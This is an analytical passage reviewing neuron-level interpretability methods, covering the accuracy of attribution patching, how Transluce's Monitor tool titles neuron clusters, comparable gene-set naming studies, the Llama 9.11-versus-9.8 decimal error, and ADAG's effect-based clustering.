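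Most published measurements use activation patching, which is similar to ablation. Researchers give a component the value it has on a contrasting prompt, rather than setting it to zero, and observe how the output changes. *AtP* (2024) points out that a large model can have billions of components, far too many to patch one by one. Attribution patching estimates the change in output by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the component's values on the two prompts.

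The accuracy of the estimate varies enormously:

- For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* found that estimates and real effects were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the effects.
- For the outputs of whole feed-forward layers, *RelP* (2025) gives a correlation of 0.91 in Gemma 2 2B but just 0.006 in GPT-2 large.
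- In π0.5, a model that controls robots, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.089).
- Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. For the five heads with the largest real effects in Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was about 20% of the range of real effects on two tasks and 53% on a third. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by real effect but 27th by the estimate.

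Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the change, and not to the component itself. They give its main term as:

error ≈ ½ × curvature × (change in activation)²

Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes. The estimate grows in proportion to the change in activation, but the error from curvature grows with the square of that change. A whole layer or an attention head usually changes the model's state far more than a single neuron does, so single neurons should be easier to estimate.

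The best evidence on single neurons supports this. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched every neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B on simple tasks, such as completing a fact or choosing the right verb form. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, as in Llama. The errors of the plain gradient estimate, added up over a layer, were only 1.4 to 1.8% of the real effects. Attribution may therefore be much more accurate for individual neurons than the results for heads and layers suggest.

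It is less clear that Monitor's attributions are this accurate. Setting a neuron to zero can be a larger change than giving it the value from a similar prompt, especially if its activation is extreme. If the curvature is the same, a neuron that is four times as active has four times the relative error. The neurons that Monitor surfaces by activation may therefore be the ones whose effects are hardest to estimate. This is inferred from the formula rather than measured on Llama.

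Errors may also add up when users read neurons in groups. Zhang and colleagues found that in 43 to 51% of cases, depending on the task, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors in the same direction. If the neurons in a cluster have positive and negative effects that partly cancel, but their errors are in the same direction, the estimate for the cluster can be worse than the estimates for its members.

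Exact measurements are slow but now feasible. Zhang and colleagues needed 53 to 125 seconds to patch all the neurons of one layer on a single graphics processor. At that speed, patching Llama's 32 layers would take about 30 to 70 minutes for one short prompt and one answer word. That is too slow for an interactive tool, but a user who wants to rely on a title could directly test the hundred or so neurons behind it.

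## What does the summarizing model add?

According to Transluce's description of Monitor, GPT-4o mini writes each cluster title from the shortened labels alone, without activations, exemplars or attributions. It therefore can't distinguish a neuron that peaked on the user's question from one that peaked on the last word of the reply, or a label with a simulation score of 0.9 from one with a score of 0.2. Any idea in a title that is not in the labels comes from GPT-4o mini's general knowledge.

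One advantage of the narrow input is that the title's theme has to come from the labels. If GPT-4o mini doesn't receive the conversation, it can't write a title about trains just because the user asked about a trolley.

### What shortening removes

Suppose a user asks Llama for help with the script of a hospital drama, and five neurons end up in one cluster. These labels are invented:

| Full label | Shortened label |
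|---|---|
| Doctors as characters in television dramas | doctors |
| Names of hospitals in celebrity news | hospitals |
| The adjective "patient", as in "please be patient" | the word "patient" |
| Illness as a metaphor for a failing company | illness |
| Statements that a product does not cure a disease | cures for disease |

GPT-4o mini might title this cluster "healthcare, illness, medical treatment", which is a fair summary of the right-hand column. But none of the five neurons responds to healthcare in general, and the ones for the adjective "patient" and for failing companies have nothing to do with medicine. The label about products is also missing the word "not". A user could infer from the title that Llama drew on medical knowledge for the script, but no neuron in the cluster supports that.

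Monitor shortens the labels before it groups them, so losing a qualifier can also put a neuron in the wrong cluster. The full label about failing companies would probably be closer to labels about business, but once it is shortened to "illness", it fits with labels about doctors and hospitals.

The example is deliberately extreme. Many real labels would lose little meaning when shortened. For example, "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" means nearly the same as "reinforcement learning".

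### The coherence rating

After the grouping, the only check on a cluster's content is GPT-4o mini's own similarity rating, where 1 is the best score. The rating measures how close the labels are to one another, not whether the title fits them, so five labels about tennis could get a 1 under the title "sports". GPT-4o mini also rates the same shortened wording that the embedding model has already matched as similar. The rating can catch a cluster in which the embedding model matched phrases that only look alike, but it can't catch a cluster of similar labels that are all wrong, so the five medical labels would probably pass.

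A summarizer could also be allowed to leave a group unnamed when it finds no common theme. Transluce's description of Monitor mentions no such option, though the prompt in the released code, Transluce's *observatory* (2024), would show whether one exists. The closest equivalent in the procedure as described is a poor rating, which keeps the cluster off the screen. How well this works depends on whether a language model can recognize a group that shouldn't be named.

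### How well language models name groups of genes

Biologists have studied a similar problem. An experiment may show that 40 genes become more active after a drug treatment, and the researchers then want to know what function those genes share. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) gave lists of genes to five language models and asked each model for a short name, an explanation and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

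The team took gene lists with known answers from the Gene Ontology, a database in which expert curators record which genes take part in which biological process. GPT-4 named 1,000 of these gene sets, and the team used embeddings to compare each name with the one the curators had chosen. They counted a close match if the curators' name was more similar to GPT-4's name than at least 95% of the names in the database's biological process branch were. GPT-4 achieved this for 60% of the sets, using only the gene symbols and what it had learned in training.

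About a third of the remaining names were broader than the curators' names. For example, GPT-4 named a set of genes that slow the breakdown of triglycerides, a type of fat, "Lipid Metabolism and Trafficking". That name doesn't mention triglycerides or that the genes slow their breakdown. GPT-4 chose these broader names despite instructions in the prompt to be specific and avoid generic names. The invented medical labels lost their qualifiers in much the same way.

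This count may understate the share of overly broad names, because a broad name can still pass as a close match. For the genes that respond to X-rays, GPT-4 proposed "DNA Damage Response and Repair", which counted as a match at the 99th percentile although many things besides X-rays damage DNA.

But a name that differs from the curators' choice isn't always wrong. The curators list one set, made up of two signalling proteins and their receptor, under the growth of branches on certain immune cells. GPT-4 named the set after lymphocyte homing, the movement of other immune cells to their destinations in the body. Hu and colleagues point out that the three proteins are essential for that process too. Some clusters of neurons may also have two accurate titles, but the user sees only one.

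### Groups with nothing in common

The gene study's control experiment is its most useful part for judging Monitor. For 100 of the gene sets, the team made one version with half the genes replaced by random ones and another with only random genes. The team prompted the model to name a set "System of unrelated proteins" and give it a confidence of 0 if its genes had no prominent process in common.

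GPT-4 declined to name a function for 87% of the random sets, while it gave 98% of the real sets a confidence of at least 0.8. The standard statistical method was similarly cautious, finding no significant function for 85% of the random sets. Of 300 groups from real experiments, GPT-4 named 133 with a confidence of 0.8 or more and declined to name the rest. A language model can therefore leave a group unnamed if the prompt gives it a clear way to do so.

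Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct proposed names about as close to the curators' as GPT-4's were, but they were falsely confident about random sets. A model that writes good titles may therefore still be bad at rating the groups behind them. GPT-4o mini, which both writes the titles and rates the groups in Monitor, was not among the five models tested.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a much less reassuring result in a follow-up study, *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*. They adapted the method for GPT-4o and asked it for up to five possible functions per gene set, each with a confidence score. They started with 4,146 gene sets and gradually replaced the genes with random ones. The average confidence fell only from 0.75 for the original sets to 0.69 when every gene was random. Many scores were round values such as 0.70 or 0.75.

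GPT-4o also kept proposing functions for the random sets. After the team replaced every gene in a set related to the organization of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, GPT-4o still proposed five functions, with confidence scores between 0.50 and 0.70. Across all 4,146 sets, it proposed at least 20,548 functions at every level of replacement, or 99% of the maximum of five per set.

A simple calculation could detect a difference that the confidence scores missed. Tan and colleagues embedded each proposed function and a description of each gene, then tested whether the genes in the set were closer to the function than other genes were. The share of proposals that passed was 83.2% for the original sets, 43.2% for sets with half the genes replaced, and 6.4% for sets of only random genes. A Monitor user would learn little from using the same test to compare titles with labels. Tan and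 colleagues used text-embedding-3-large, the same embedding model that Monitor uses to form its clusters, so the labels in a cluster are already similar and most titles would pass.

The two studies used different models and different prompts, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap between their results. The prompt is a likely cause, since a request for up to five functions encourages a model to supply five. Monitor prompts for a title and a rating, and its ratings could be as informative as GPT-4's confidence scores or as uninformative as GPT-4o's. Giving GPT-4o mini groups of randomly chosen labels would be an easy way to find out.

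### How genes differ from neurons

Naming a cluster of neurons is easier in one respect than naming a gene set. GPT-4o mini only has to find what several English phrases have in common, while GPT-4's task required knowledge of what each gene does.

In other respects, neurons are harder to summarize well than genes. Biologists have studied many genes for years, so readers can check what a model writes about them against the literature. Four scientists on the gene study did this for 403 sentences from GPT-4's explanations and could fully verify 88% of them. A neuron label is another model's guess, and there is usually no literature to check it against.

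The explanations also left room for exceptions. GPT-4 named one group of 13 proteins "Endosomal Sorting and Trafficking", after a transport system inside cells, but wrote that two of them, REN and SNRPA1, were not directly related to that system. A Monitor title of a few words is too short for such a note.

Monitor's clusters are also never random, because the grouping puts similar phrases together, so GPT-4o mini will seldom have to title a list without a theme. A more likely problem is a list with an obvious theme that the neurons don't share, such as the five medical labels. An experiment with random gene sets doesn't test for that.

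### When the describing model relies on its own knowledge

GPT-4o mini can also add a theme that no label contains. Suppose a cluster has three neurons labeled "railway switches", "runaway vehicles" and "people on railway tracks". GPT-4o mini was trained on many discussions of the trolley problem, so it might summarize the cluster as "trolley problem, ethical dilemmas". None of the labels concerns ethics, but a user who read that summary would probably conclude that Llama had recognized a moral dilemma.

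Related methods have this problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods in which one language model, the verbalizer, receives the activations of another, the target, and answers questions about them in plain English. Patchscopes inserts the activations for a single token into the verbalizer, which needs no extra training if it is a copy of the target. LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions and gives it the activations for all tokens at one layer.

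They began with questions from earlier evaluations of such systems, like naming a country's currency after the target has read a text about that country. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both target and verbalizer, LIT answered 64% correctly on average and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also got 64% when it read the text without any activations. A good score on these questions is therefore not evidence that the verbalizer learned anything from the target beyond what the text contained.

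The team then trained the target on biographies of invented people, to give it facts that the verbalizer lacked. In one version, each person's country and tastes fitted the usual associations of their name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the team shuffled these details among the people and trained a target on the result, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, which suggests that the verbalizer's answers were guesses based on the names. In another version, even the countries and foods were made up. The target had learned these facts, but neither method got any answers right.

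Li and colleagues also taught the made-up facts only to the verbalizer. The target had never seen these facts, so a faithful description of it shouldn't contain them. LIT still gave answers that matched the made-up facts in 12 to 45% of cases, depending on the kind of question, and Patchscopes did so in 24 to 50%. LIT averaged 27% across the six kinds of question, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts. A user couldn't have told from the answers alone whether the target knew the facts.

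These experiments only partly resemble Monitor. The verbalizer has to interpret raw activations, while GPT-4o mini gets readable phrases and so has less to guess. Li and colleagues also asked for specific facts rather than a common theme. Their results matter most for clusters with vague or mixed labels, where GPT-4o mini has to guess more.

### A synthesis that differs from its labels

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) includes examples of cluster summaries that look nothing like the labels of the cluster's members. Levinson clustered features, the units of a sparse autoencoder, by their directions in the internal space of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. He looked for clusters whose combined activity forms a shape such as a triangle, in which each corner might stand for a different state of the text.

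For each of 13 such clusters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the corners in 20 independent rounds, and the paper gives a synthesis of the results. It also lists the labels that GPT-4o mini had written for the individual features. In one cluster of six features, the corners and the features most active there were:

| Corner, according to the synthesis | Label of the most active feature | Share of the cluster's activity at that corner |
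|---|---|---|
| Third-person and impersonal text | Code-related terms and programming concepts | 99% |
| First-person, subjective text | References to non-profit organizations and charitable donations | 97% |
| Second-person address and instructions | Conversational expressions and phrases | 100% |

The synthesis suggests a cluster about grammatical person, but none of the six feature labels mentions it. Three of the labels concern code syntax, punctuation and religious practices.

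This mismatch doesn't prove that Claude invented the theme. The paper doesn't specify what material Claude received in each round. If Claude processed texts from near each corner, it may have identified a real pattern that GPT-4o mini had missed in the individual features. The feature labels could also be wrong, for the same reasons neuron labels can be.

Levinson therefore tested the descriptions. Another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, had to match unseen text from near each corner to the right description. For the second-person corner, it scored 0.069, less than half the 0.15 he required, and he calls this corner a "phantom vertex". Steering Gemma between the other two corners changed its text as expected 67% of the time in one direction and 43% in the other. These tests give the synthesis some support for first and third person, but almost none for second person.

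Repeating the labeling 20 times also tested whether the descriptions were stable. Only one of the 13 clusters was rated "high" for consistency. Its corners stood for instructions, promotional text and metadata. Its steering score was 0.118, the lowest of the eight clusters he steered, while three control clusters made of randomly chosen features scored between 0.150 and 0.358. Steering results from so few clusters are noisy, but they don't support the idea that a description is accurate because a model keeps producing it.

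Monitor groups neurons with similar labels, so its summaries are less likely to differ this much from the labels. But this grouping also makes a wrong title harder to notice. If several similar labels are all mistaken, the title will match them, and a user who checks it against the individual labels will find no discrepancy.

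## Did Bible-verse neurons make Llama say 9.11 is larger than 9.8?

When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answers 9.11. Transluce used this mistake to demonstrate Monitor at its launch, and the demonstration included a list of titles describing active neurons. The team also set those neurons to zero and counted how many answers changed, so readers can compare the explanation the titles suggest with the effect of removing the neurons.

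### The story the clusters suggest

Monitor showed clusters of neurons about the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses. Each has an obvious link to a number in the question. Americans write September 11 as 9/11, falling objects near the Earth's surface accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, and 9.11 looks like a reference to chapter 9, verse 11.

Two of the clusters also suggest why Llama picks the wrong number. September 11 comes after September 8, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. In both cases the digits after the separator form a whole number, and 11 is more than 8. The gravity cluster might explain why 9.8 is familiar to Llama, but not why Llama would rank it below 9.11.

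Monitor often shows themes that echo the prompt, whether or not they affect the answer. Dasdan and colleagues saw such themes in their moral questions and call the pattern "situational anchoring". They suggest that incidental wording could change a model's verdict through the neurons it activates, but they also list a simpler possibility, that the neurons fire only because the words are there. Their study didn't include the interventions needed to distinguish between these possibilities. Transluce also explained the 9.11 error as an effect of incidental wording on the answer through the neurons it activates, and its team did intervene on the neurons.

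### What happened without the neurons

Transluce tested Llama on 1,280 comparisons of two decimal numbers:

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54 to 57% |
| 500 neurons for Bible verses | 76% |
| A combined set covering more than one concept | 79% in the table, 77% in the text |

The 500 neurons are about 0.1% of the neurons in the model, and without them Llama got roughly 270 more comparisons right. If the comparisons are independent, chance would move an accuracy of 55% by up to about 3 percentage points in either direction. The results for random neurons are within that range, and the result for Bible-verse neurons is far outside it.

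Transluce's write-up gives two figures for the combined set, which differ by about 26 comparisons. The difference hardly affects the main result, but it changes how much the other concepts added to the effect of the Bible neurons. By one figure they added 3 points, and by the other only 1, which could easily be chance.

Random neurons are also a fairly weak baseline. A neuron picked at random is usually much less active on these questions than one that Monitor surfaces, so setting it to zero removes less activity. A harder test would use neurons that are equally active on the same questions but have unrelated labels.

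Even so, the experiment is good evidence that these 500 neurons affect the answer. So few neurons could plausibly matter, because an even smaller group does in a related task. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that setting 28 neurons in layer 18 of the base Llama-3.1-8B (the version without chat training) to zero cuts the model's accuracy at addition from about 94% to 24%.

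### Does Llama read the numbers as verses?

The experiment doesn't establish that Llama treats 9.8 and 9.11 as places in the Bible. Transluce itself gives several reasons for caution.

The neurons may just interfere with the comparison. Every active neuron adds to the information that later layers use, so removing irrelevant additions could make the correct comparison easier, even if Llama never applied the order of verses to the numbers.

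They may also be polysemantic, in which case their effect on the answer could come from something the label leaves out, such as a repeating pattern in numbers. The 28 addition neurons are organized by such patterns, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with a period of 10, for example, would respond similarly to 3, 13 and 23. If the strongest exemplars of a periodic neuron came from scripture, an explainer could easily label it "Bible verses". A neuron that responds to any two numbers with a separator between them could get the same label. It isn't known how many of Transluce's 500 neurons are of either kind.

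Transluce also mentions a cluster about climbing that turned out not to matter, although climbing could explain the error just as well as the Bible could. American rock climbers grade routes 5.9, 5.10 and 5.11 in increasing order of difficulty, so a climber would also rank 5.11 above 5.8. A user who saw only the cluster titles would have had no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

Transluce's last caveat is that the team chose the concepts on the same examples it used for testing. Luck in choosing can't explain a gain of 21 points, because with 1,280 comparisons the best of ten useless concepts would gain only about 2 points by chance. A more serious risk is that the chosen concepts depend on a peculiarity of these examples and would be less useful on others.

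A more direct test of the verse explanation would be to turn off the 500 neurons and ask Llama about real verses, such as whether John 9:11 comes after John 9:8. If the neurons supply the order of verses, Llama should get worse at these questions. If it answers them as well as before, the neurons probably do something else.

### In every pair, the shorter number was larger

In every pair that Transluce tested, the number with one decimal digit is the larger one, as in 9.8 and 9.11. A model could therefore get all 1,280 examples right by always naming the number with one decimal digit, without comparing anything. The following argument is an inference from that design and seems to have no published test.

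Because of this design, accuracy equals the share of answers that name the number with one decimal digit. Setting the Bible neurons to zero raised that share from 55% to 76%. Llama may have become better at comparing decimals, or it may only have become more likely to pick the number with fewer digits.

If the shift depended only on format, accuracy on pairs like 9.3 and 9.45, where the longer number is larger, would fall from 45% to 24%. Accuracy on an even mix of both kinds of pair would stay at 50%, so the improvement would disappear.

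Two further kinds of pair would separate these explanations:

| Pair | If the neurons cause a verse reading, removing them should | If removing them only favours one decimal digit, it should |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | raise accuracy | raise accuracy |
| 9.3 and 9.45 | change little, since 9.45 is larger on either reading | lower accuracy |
| 8.11 and 9.8 | change little, since chapter 9 follows chapter 8 | raise accuracy, if Llama still makes mistakes here |

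Each pair should also appear in both orders, because some models favour the number in a particular position. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, whatever the values were. The prompt included one worked example, and these two models copied its pattern superficially.

*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, an informal study, tested Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT on questions of the form "Is a > b?", with the correct answers split about evenly between yes and no. For decimals of different lengths, Gemma was right 100% of the time when the answer was yes and 15% of the time when it was no. A test with only questions whose correct answer was yes would have made Gemma look perfect, although its accuracy across both kinds of question was about 58%.

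The study then ranked the 9,216 neurons in Gemma's last feed-forward layer by how much they pushed the model towards the wrong answer, using a gradient-based estimate similar to attribution. Setting the 50 most harmful neurons to zero improved accuracy considerably, and choosing the neurons on one part of the data and testing them on another gave similar results. The improvement came from neurons that contributed to a general bias towards "yes". The study didn't use labels, but a user who gave some of these neurons a topical title could have built a story around that topic. The research took only about 15 hours and used a different model, so it only gives a reason to run the balanced test on Llama.

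### Explanations without the Bible

Researchers have proposed several other causes for errors of this kind, the simplest of which is how models split numbers into tokens. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), models often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". They then compare the last tokens and rank 9.11 higher because 11 is more than 9.

This predicts the same mistakes as the verse explanation, because in both the model treats the digits after the point as a whole number. It could also explain why Monitor surfaced those clusters. Verses, dates and software versions all contain numbers of this form, so neurons that respond to any of them might fire on 9.11, and some of the clusters could be side effects of how the model handles the number. However, removing the Bible neurons changed the answers in Transluce's experiment, which is evidence against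 their being only a side effect.

A related explanation is that models represent each digit of a number separately instead of storing its value as a single quantity, as Levy and Geva (2024) found in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They started by observing that wrong answers to numerical problems often have errors scattered across the digits, rather than being simply close to the correct value. This finding makes comparison mistakes easier to understand, but it doesn't predict which number Llama will choose. A model that correctly compared 9.8 and 9.11 digit by digit would compare 8 with 1 after the decimal point and answer 9.8.

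Models also confuse numbers with strings of characters. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) gives the example of a model that needs a compound at 785 parts per million and has to choose the test tube with the most similar concentration. The right choice is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785. All the models tested made some errors like this, and the Llama-3.1 models were substantially more prone to them. But this tendency can't fully explain the 9.11 error either, because "9.8" comes after "9.11" in dictionary order, which would favour the right answer.

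A model that gives the wrong answer may still contain the correct comparison. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested models on pairs of numbers written in different notations. A simple classifier using the models' internal values identified the larger number more than 90% of the time, but the open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly only 50 to 70% of the time. In the Gemma study, too, the correct answer was easier to read from the layers just before the last one than from the last layer itself. These results fit Transluce's suggestion that something distracts Llama, but they don't show that the distraction is the Bible.

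Several of these influences could operate together. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied comparisons such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The models they tested were least accurate when the two quantities were close. A linear formula predicted which quantity a model would prefer from the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. Changing the parts of a model's internal state associated with these differences shifted its answers. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that models rely more on a collection of rough rules than on converting both quantities to the same unit.

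If Llama compares plain decimals in a similar way, a small change to one cue could reverse many close decisions. The Bible neurons would then be one cause of the error but not the only one, so it would not be surprising that 24% of answers stayed wrong without them. But Sasaki and colleagues studied quantities with units, so their findings may not apply to plain decimals.

### Does the error depend on the prompt?

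In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) studied the same question in the same Llama model and attributed the mistake to the prompt's format. Llama answered 9.11 when "Q:" and "A:" marked the question and answer, and nearly always did so in its normal chat format. It correctly chose 9.8 when the question was followed only by "Answer:".

Sandoval then copied parts of the model's computation from one format to another. Copying the output of the attention part of layer 10 from the "Answer:" run into the "Q:" run corrected the answer, and copying it in the other direction caused the error. Copying whole layers produced gibberish. The attention part of this layer has 32 heads. He reports that copying any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads was enough to correct the answer, while copying odd-numbered heads never corrected it.

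If he is right about the format, the resemblance between 9.11 and a Bible verse can't be the whole explanation, because the numbers are the same in every format. The two accounts could still be compatible, since attention in layer 10 moves information that later feed-forward layers use, and so could influence how strongly the Bible neurons fire. Comparing how strongly those neurons fire in the two formats would be a good test of this.

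Sandoval ran Monitor's code and came close to making this comparison. He lists ten neurons that were active on the tokens of "9.11", with activations that differed only slightly between the formats (one went from 1.68 to 1.80). He doesn't give their labels, so they can't be matched to Transluce's Bible neurons. He also steered eight neurons that he suspected of causing the error towards their values in the successful format, but this never corrected the answer. Transluce's test was different, because it set 500 neurons chosen by concept to zero, so Sandoval's result isn't a failed replication.

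The paper has serious weaknesses:

- Sandoval tested five pairs of numbers and writes that the repair works for 80% of them. His own results show it working for one. Llama had no trouble with three of the other pairs in either format, and the repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11.
- An appendix gives the "Q:" prompt as the format that reliably works, although the main text reports a 100% error rate for it.
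- He ran the main tests 1,000 times with settings that make the model choose its most likely token every time. Under these settings, repeated runs should give the same answer, so 1,000 successes are hardly more informative than one.
- Another appendix reports error rates such as 95% and 25% from 10 runs per model, but 10 runs can only give multiples of 10%.
- Testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each, as he describes, would take about 6.5 million runs. That is more than 350 per second over the 4 to 5 hours he gives for all the experiments.

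Others can easily check the effect of the format, which would be useful to know even if the rest of the paper is wrong. The division between even and odd heads needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it. All five of his pairs also have the same flaw as Transluce's test, because the number with one decimal digit is always larger.

Transluce's steering reduced the error rate from 45% to 24%, so almost half of the errors disappeared. Sandoval also makes a small mistake in calling this a 21% reduction, when it was 21 percentage points.

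### The report about the letter r

The reader who commented on Transluce's founders' letter thought the 9.11 case resembled the "berry" question, in which Llama counted no r's in the word until the reader suppressed neurons for currency and Indian cities. The reader had worked on such letter-counting errors with sparse autoencoders for some time before correcting one in Monitor.

The correct answer in this anecdote is two, which a model might well guess. If the intervention only made Llama stop answering zero, Llama could have given the right number by luck. Testing words with one or three r's, such as "car" and "strawberry", would help rule this out.

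The rupee explanation leads to a more specific prediction. It depends on "rs" looking like "Rs", so suppressing the same neurons shouldn't help Llama count the t's in "butter". If it does help, the neurons were interfering with counting letters in general, and the titles about currency and cities suggested the wrong cause.

### Does Llama know who Nicholas Carlini is?

Transluce also used Monitor to look for hidden knowledge, information that a model has learned but doesn't give in its answer. One example is the question of who Nicholas Carlini is. He is a computer scientist known for research on attacks against machine-learning systems. Monitor showed a cluster of neurons about cybersecurity, which suggests that Llama connects his name with the right field even if it doesn't say so.

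The cluster is at most evidence that Llama associates Carlini's name with cybersecurity. Llama could have learned that association from texts where the name appears near words about security, without retaining where Carlini works or what he has published. Even the association needs checking, because the cluster could come from something Llama wrote about computers in its reply. A theme could also appear for many prompts simply because many neurons have labels of that kind, so a cybersecurity cluster would be weak evidence if it appeared for most names.

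If a user steers Llama by raising the activations of the cybersecurity neurons, asks again, and Llama now correctly describes Carlini as a security researcher, that doesn't establish that Llama knew this about him. Raising these neurons makes text about security more likely whoever the question is about, so Llama might have given the same description of anyone.

Invented people make a good comparison because a model can't know anything about them. *H-Neurons* (2025), a study of neurons associated with false answers, similarly asked models about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". Any company a model named had to be a made-up answer. A researcher could apply the steering used in the Carlini example to questions about 100 invented people. If Llama calls 90 of them security researchers, its description of Carlini is almost no evidence that it knows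 about him, but the description is much stronger evidence if Llama does so for only five.

Another check would be to ask Llama about real people from other fields, such as Antonio Torralba, who is known for his work on computer vision. If steering makes Llama call him a security expert too, it is overriding whatever information the model has about him.

A steered reply that correctly places Carlini in computer security could still invent an employer, a university or a publication, in the same confident tone. Models are good at filling such gaps with plausible guesses, as Li and colleagues showed in their experiments with invented biographies. Readers can check what Llama writes about Carlini because his career is public. They may have no way to check a description of a private person, and a title about cybersecurity would make a false description look better supported than it is.

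## Do clusters built from measured effects get truer summaries?

Monitor groups neurons by the wording of their labels. Transluce's ADAG library instead estimates what each neuron responds to in a prompt and how it affects the answer, then groups the neurons that match on both. This automates a step that Anthropic researchers had done by hand.

### Groups made by hand

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model gets from a particular prompt to its next token. The points in a graph are the tokens of the prompt, the candidates for the next token, and the features active in between. These features belong to a transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's feed-forward parts using units that are mostly inactive. An arrow from one point to another shows the estimated contribution of the first to the second.

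In one example, a small model continued "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The researchers drew each group of similar features as one box and named it after its role, such as "say DAG" for features that make that token more likely. Without such groups, a graph is almost unreadable. Removing the least influential points cuts a graph to about a tenth of its points and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but it often still has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows.

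Later papers call these groups supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that a researcher takes one to two hours per graph to form and name them.

A hand-made graph can also be wrong, because the transcoder may compute the same output as the model in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed the features' activity and checked whether the model responded as the graph predicted, which it mostly did.

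### How ADAG forms its clusters

ADAG works on neurons instead of transcoder features, and on a set of similar prompts instead of a single one. In their main example, Arora and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing a given city. The procedure is:

1. For each prompt, ADAG estimates every neuron's attribution to the five most likely next tokens and keeps the neurons above a threshold.
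2. It builds two profiles for each of these neurons. The input profile records how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The output profile records how much the neuron raised or lowered each of the five candidate tokens.
3. It calculates how similar the profiles of each pair of neurons are.
4. Spectral clustering turns these similarities into groups. The method treats neurons as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar ones, and divides the network where the links are weak.

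The input profile covers the whole prompt, so it can include causes that a label based on nearby words would miss. ADAG computes both profiles from gradients in a simplified version of the model, so they are estimates.

In step 3, ADAG combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × I × O / (I + O)

Here I is the cosine similarity of the input profiles and O is that of the output profiles, with negative values counted as zero. Suppose two neurons respond to "Dallas", so I is 0.9, but they affect the answer differently, so O is only 0.1. Their harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, the cosine similarity of their output profiles is negative, so O and the harmonic mean are both zero. ADAG then averages the result over the prompts in which both neurons passed the threshold. A pair that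 appears together in only one prompt therefore gets its score from that prompt alone.

Clustering by measured effects keeps opposing neurons apart. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had opposite effects on every candidate token, compared with 10.3% of pairs for k-means, a standard clustering method. But the clusters are not sharply separated. Silhouette scores run from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when points fit a neighbouring cluster almost as well as their own. The score was only 0.19 with 64 clusters and 0.07 with 16.

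The researchers chose the number of clusters, using 64 for state capitals, 20 for an experiment on medical advice and 256 for addition. A different number would split or merge the groups, and so change their titles.

### Which descriptions get a score

ADAG averages the input and output profiles of the neurons in a cluster and describes each average separately. For inputs, it uses an explainer and a simulator that Transluce had already trained for neuron labels. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 proposes a description and, in a separate request, predicts from that description how strongly the cluster promotes or suppresses each candidate token. As with neuron labels, each description's score is a correlation, and ADAG keeps the highest-scoring description for inputs and for outputs.

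Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had made by hand for the question about Dallas:

| | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score on inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Mean score on outputs | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison favours the model somewhat. Its figures are for the best of 20 candidates per group, and raising the number of candidates from 5 to 20 improved its input scores substantially. For outputs, Claude Haiku both wrote the model's descriptions and made predictions from them, and its own wording may suit it better than the expert's. The averages also hide large differences. On inputs for the group "say Austin", the expert scored 0.665 and the model 0.437. People had made these eight groups, so the scores don't show how well ADAG describes the clusters it forms itself.

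The user mostly reads each cluster's title, which is one to three words long, rather than its descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 writes all the titles in a single request that contains both descriptions of every cluster. Its instructions are to make the titles as specific as possible and different from one another. Arora and colleagues report no score for these titles, and no simulator makes predictions from them, so a title can omit half of a well-scored description without lowering any score.

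Some of the descriptions are also barely usable. The winning input description for the "Dallas Texas" cluster lists "hard drinks" and "visited" as examples of locations, alongside Dallas and Virginia Beach. Claude Opus was probably right to leave the odd parts out of the title, but this makes the title look much cleaner than the evidence behind it.

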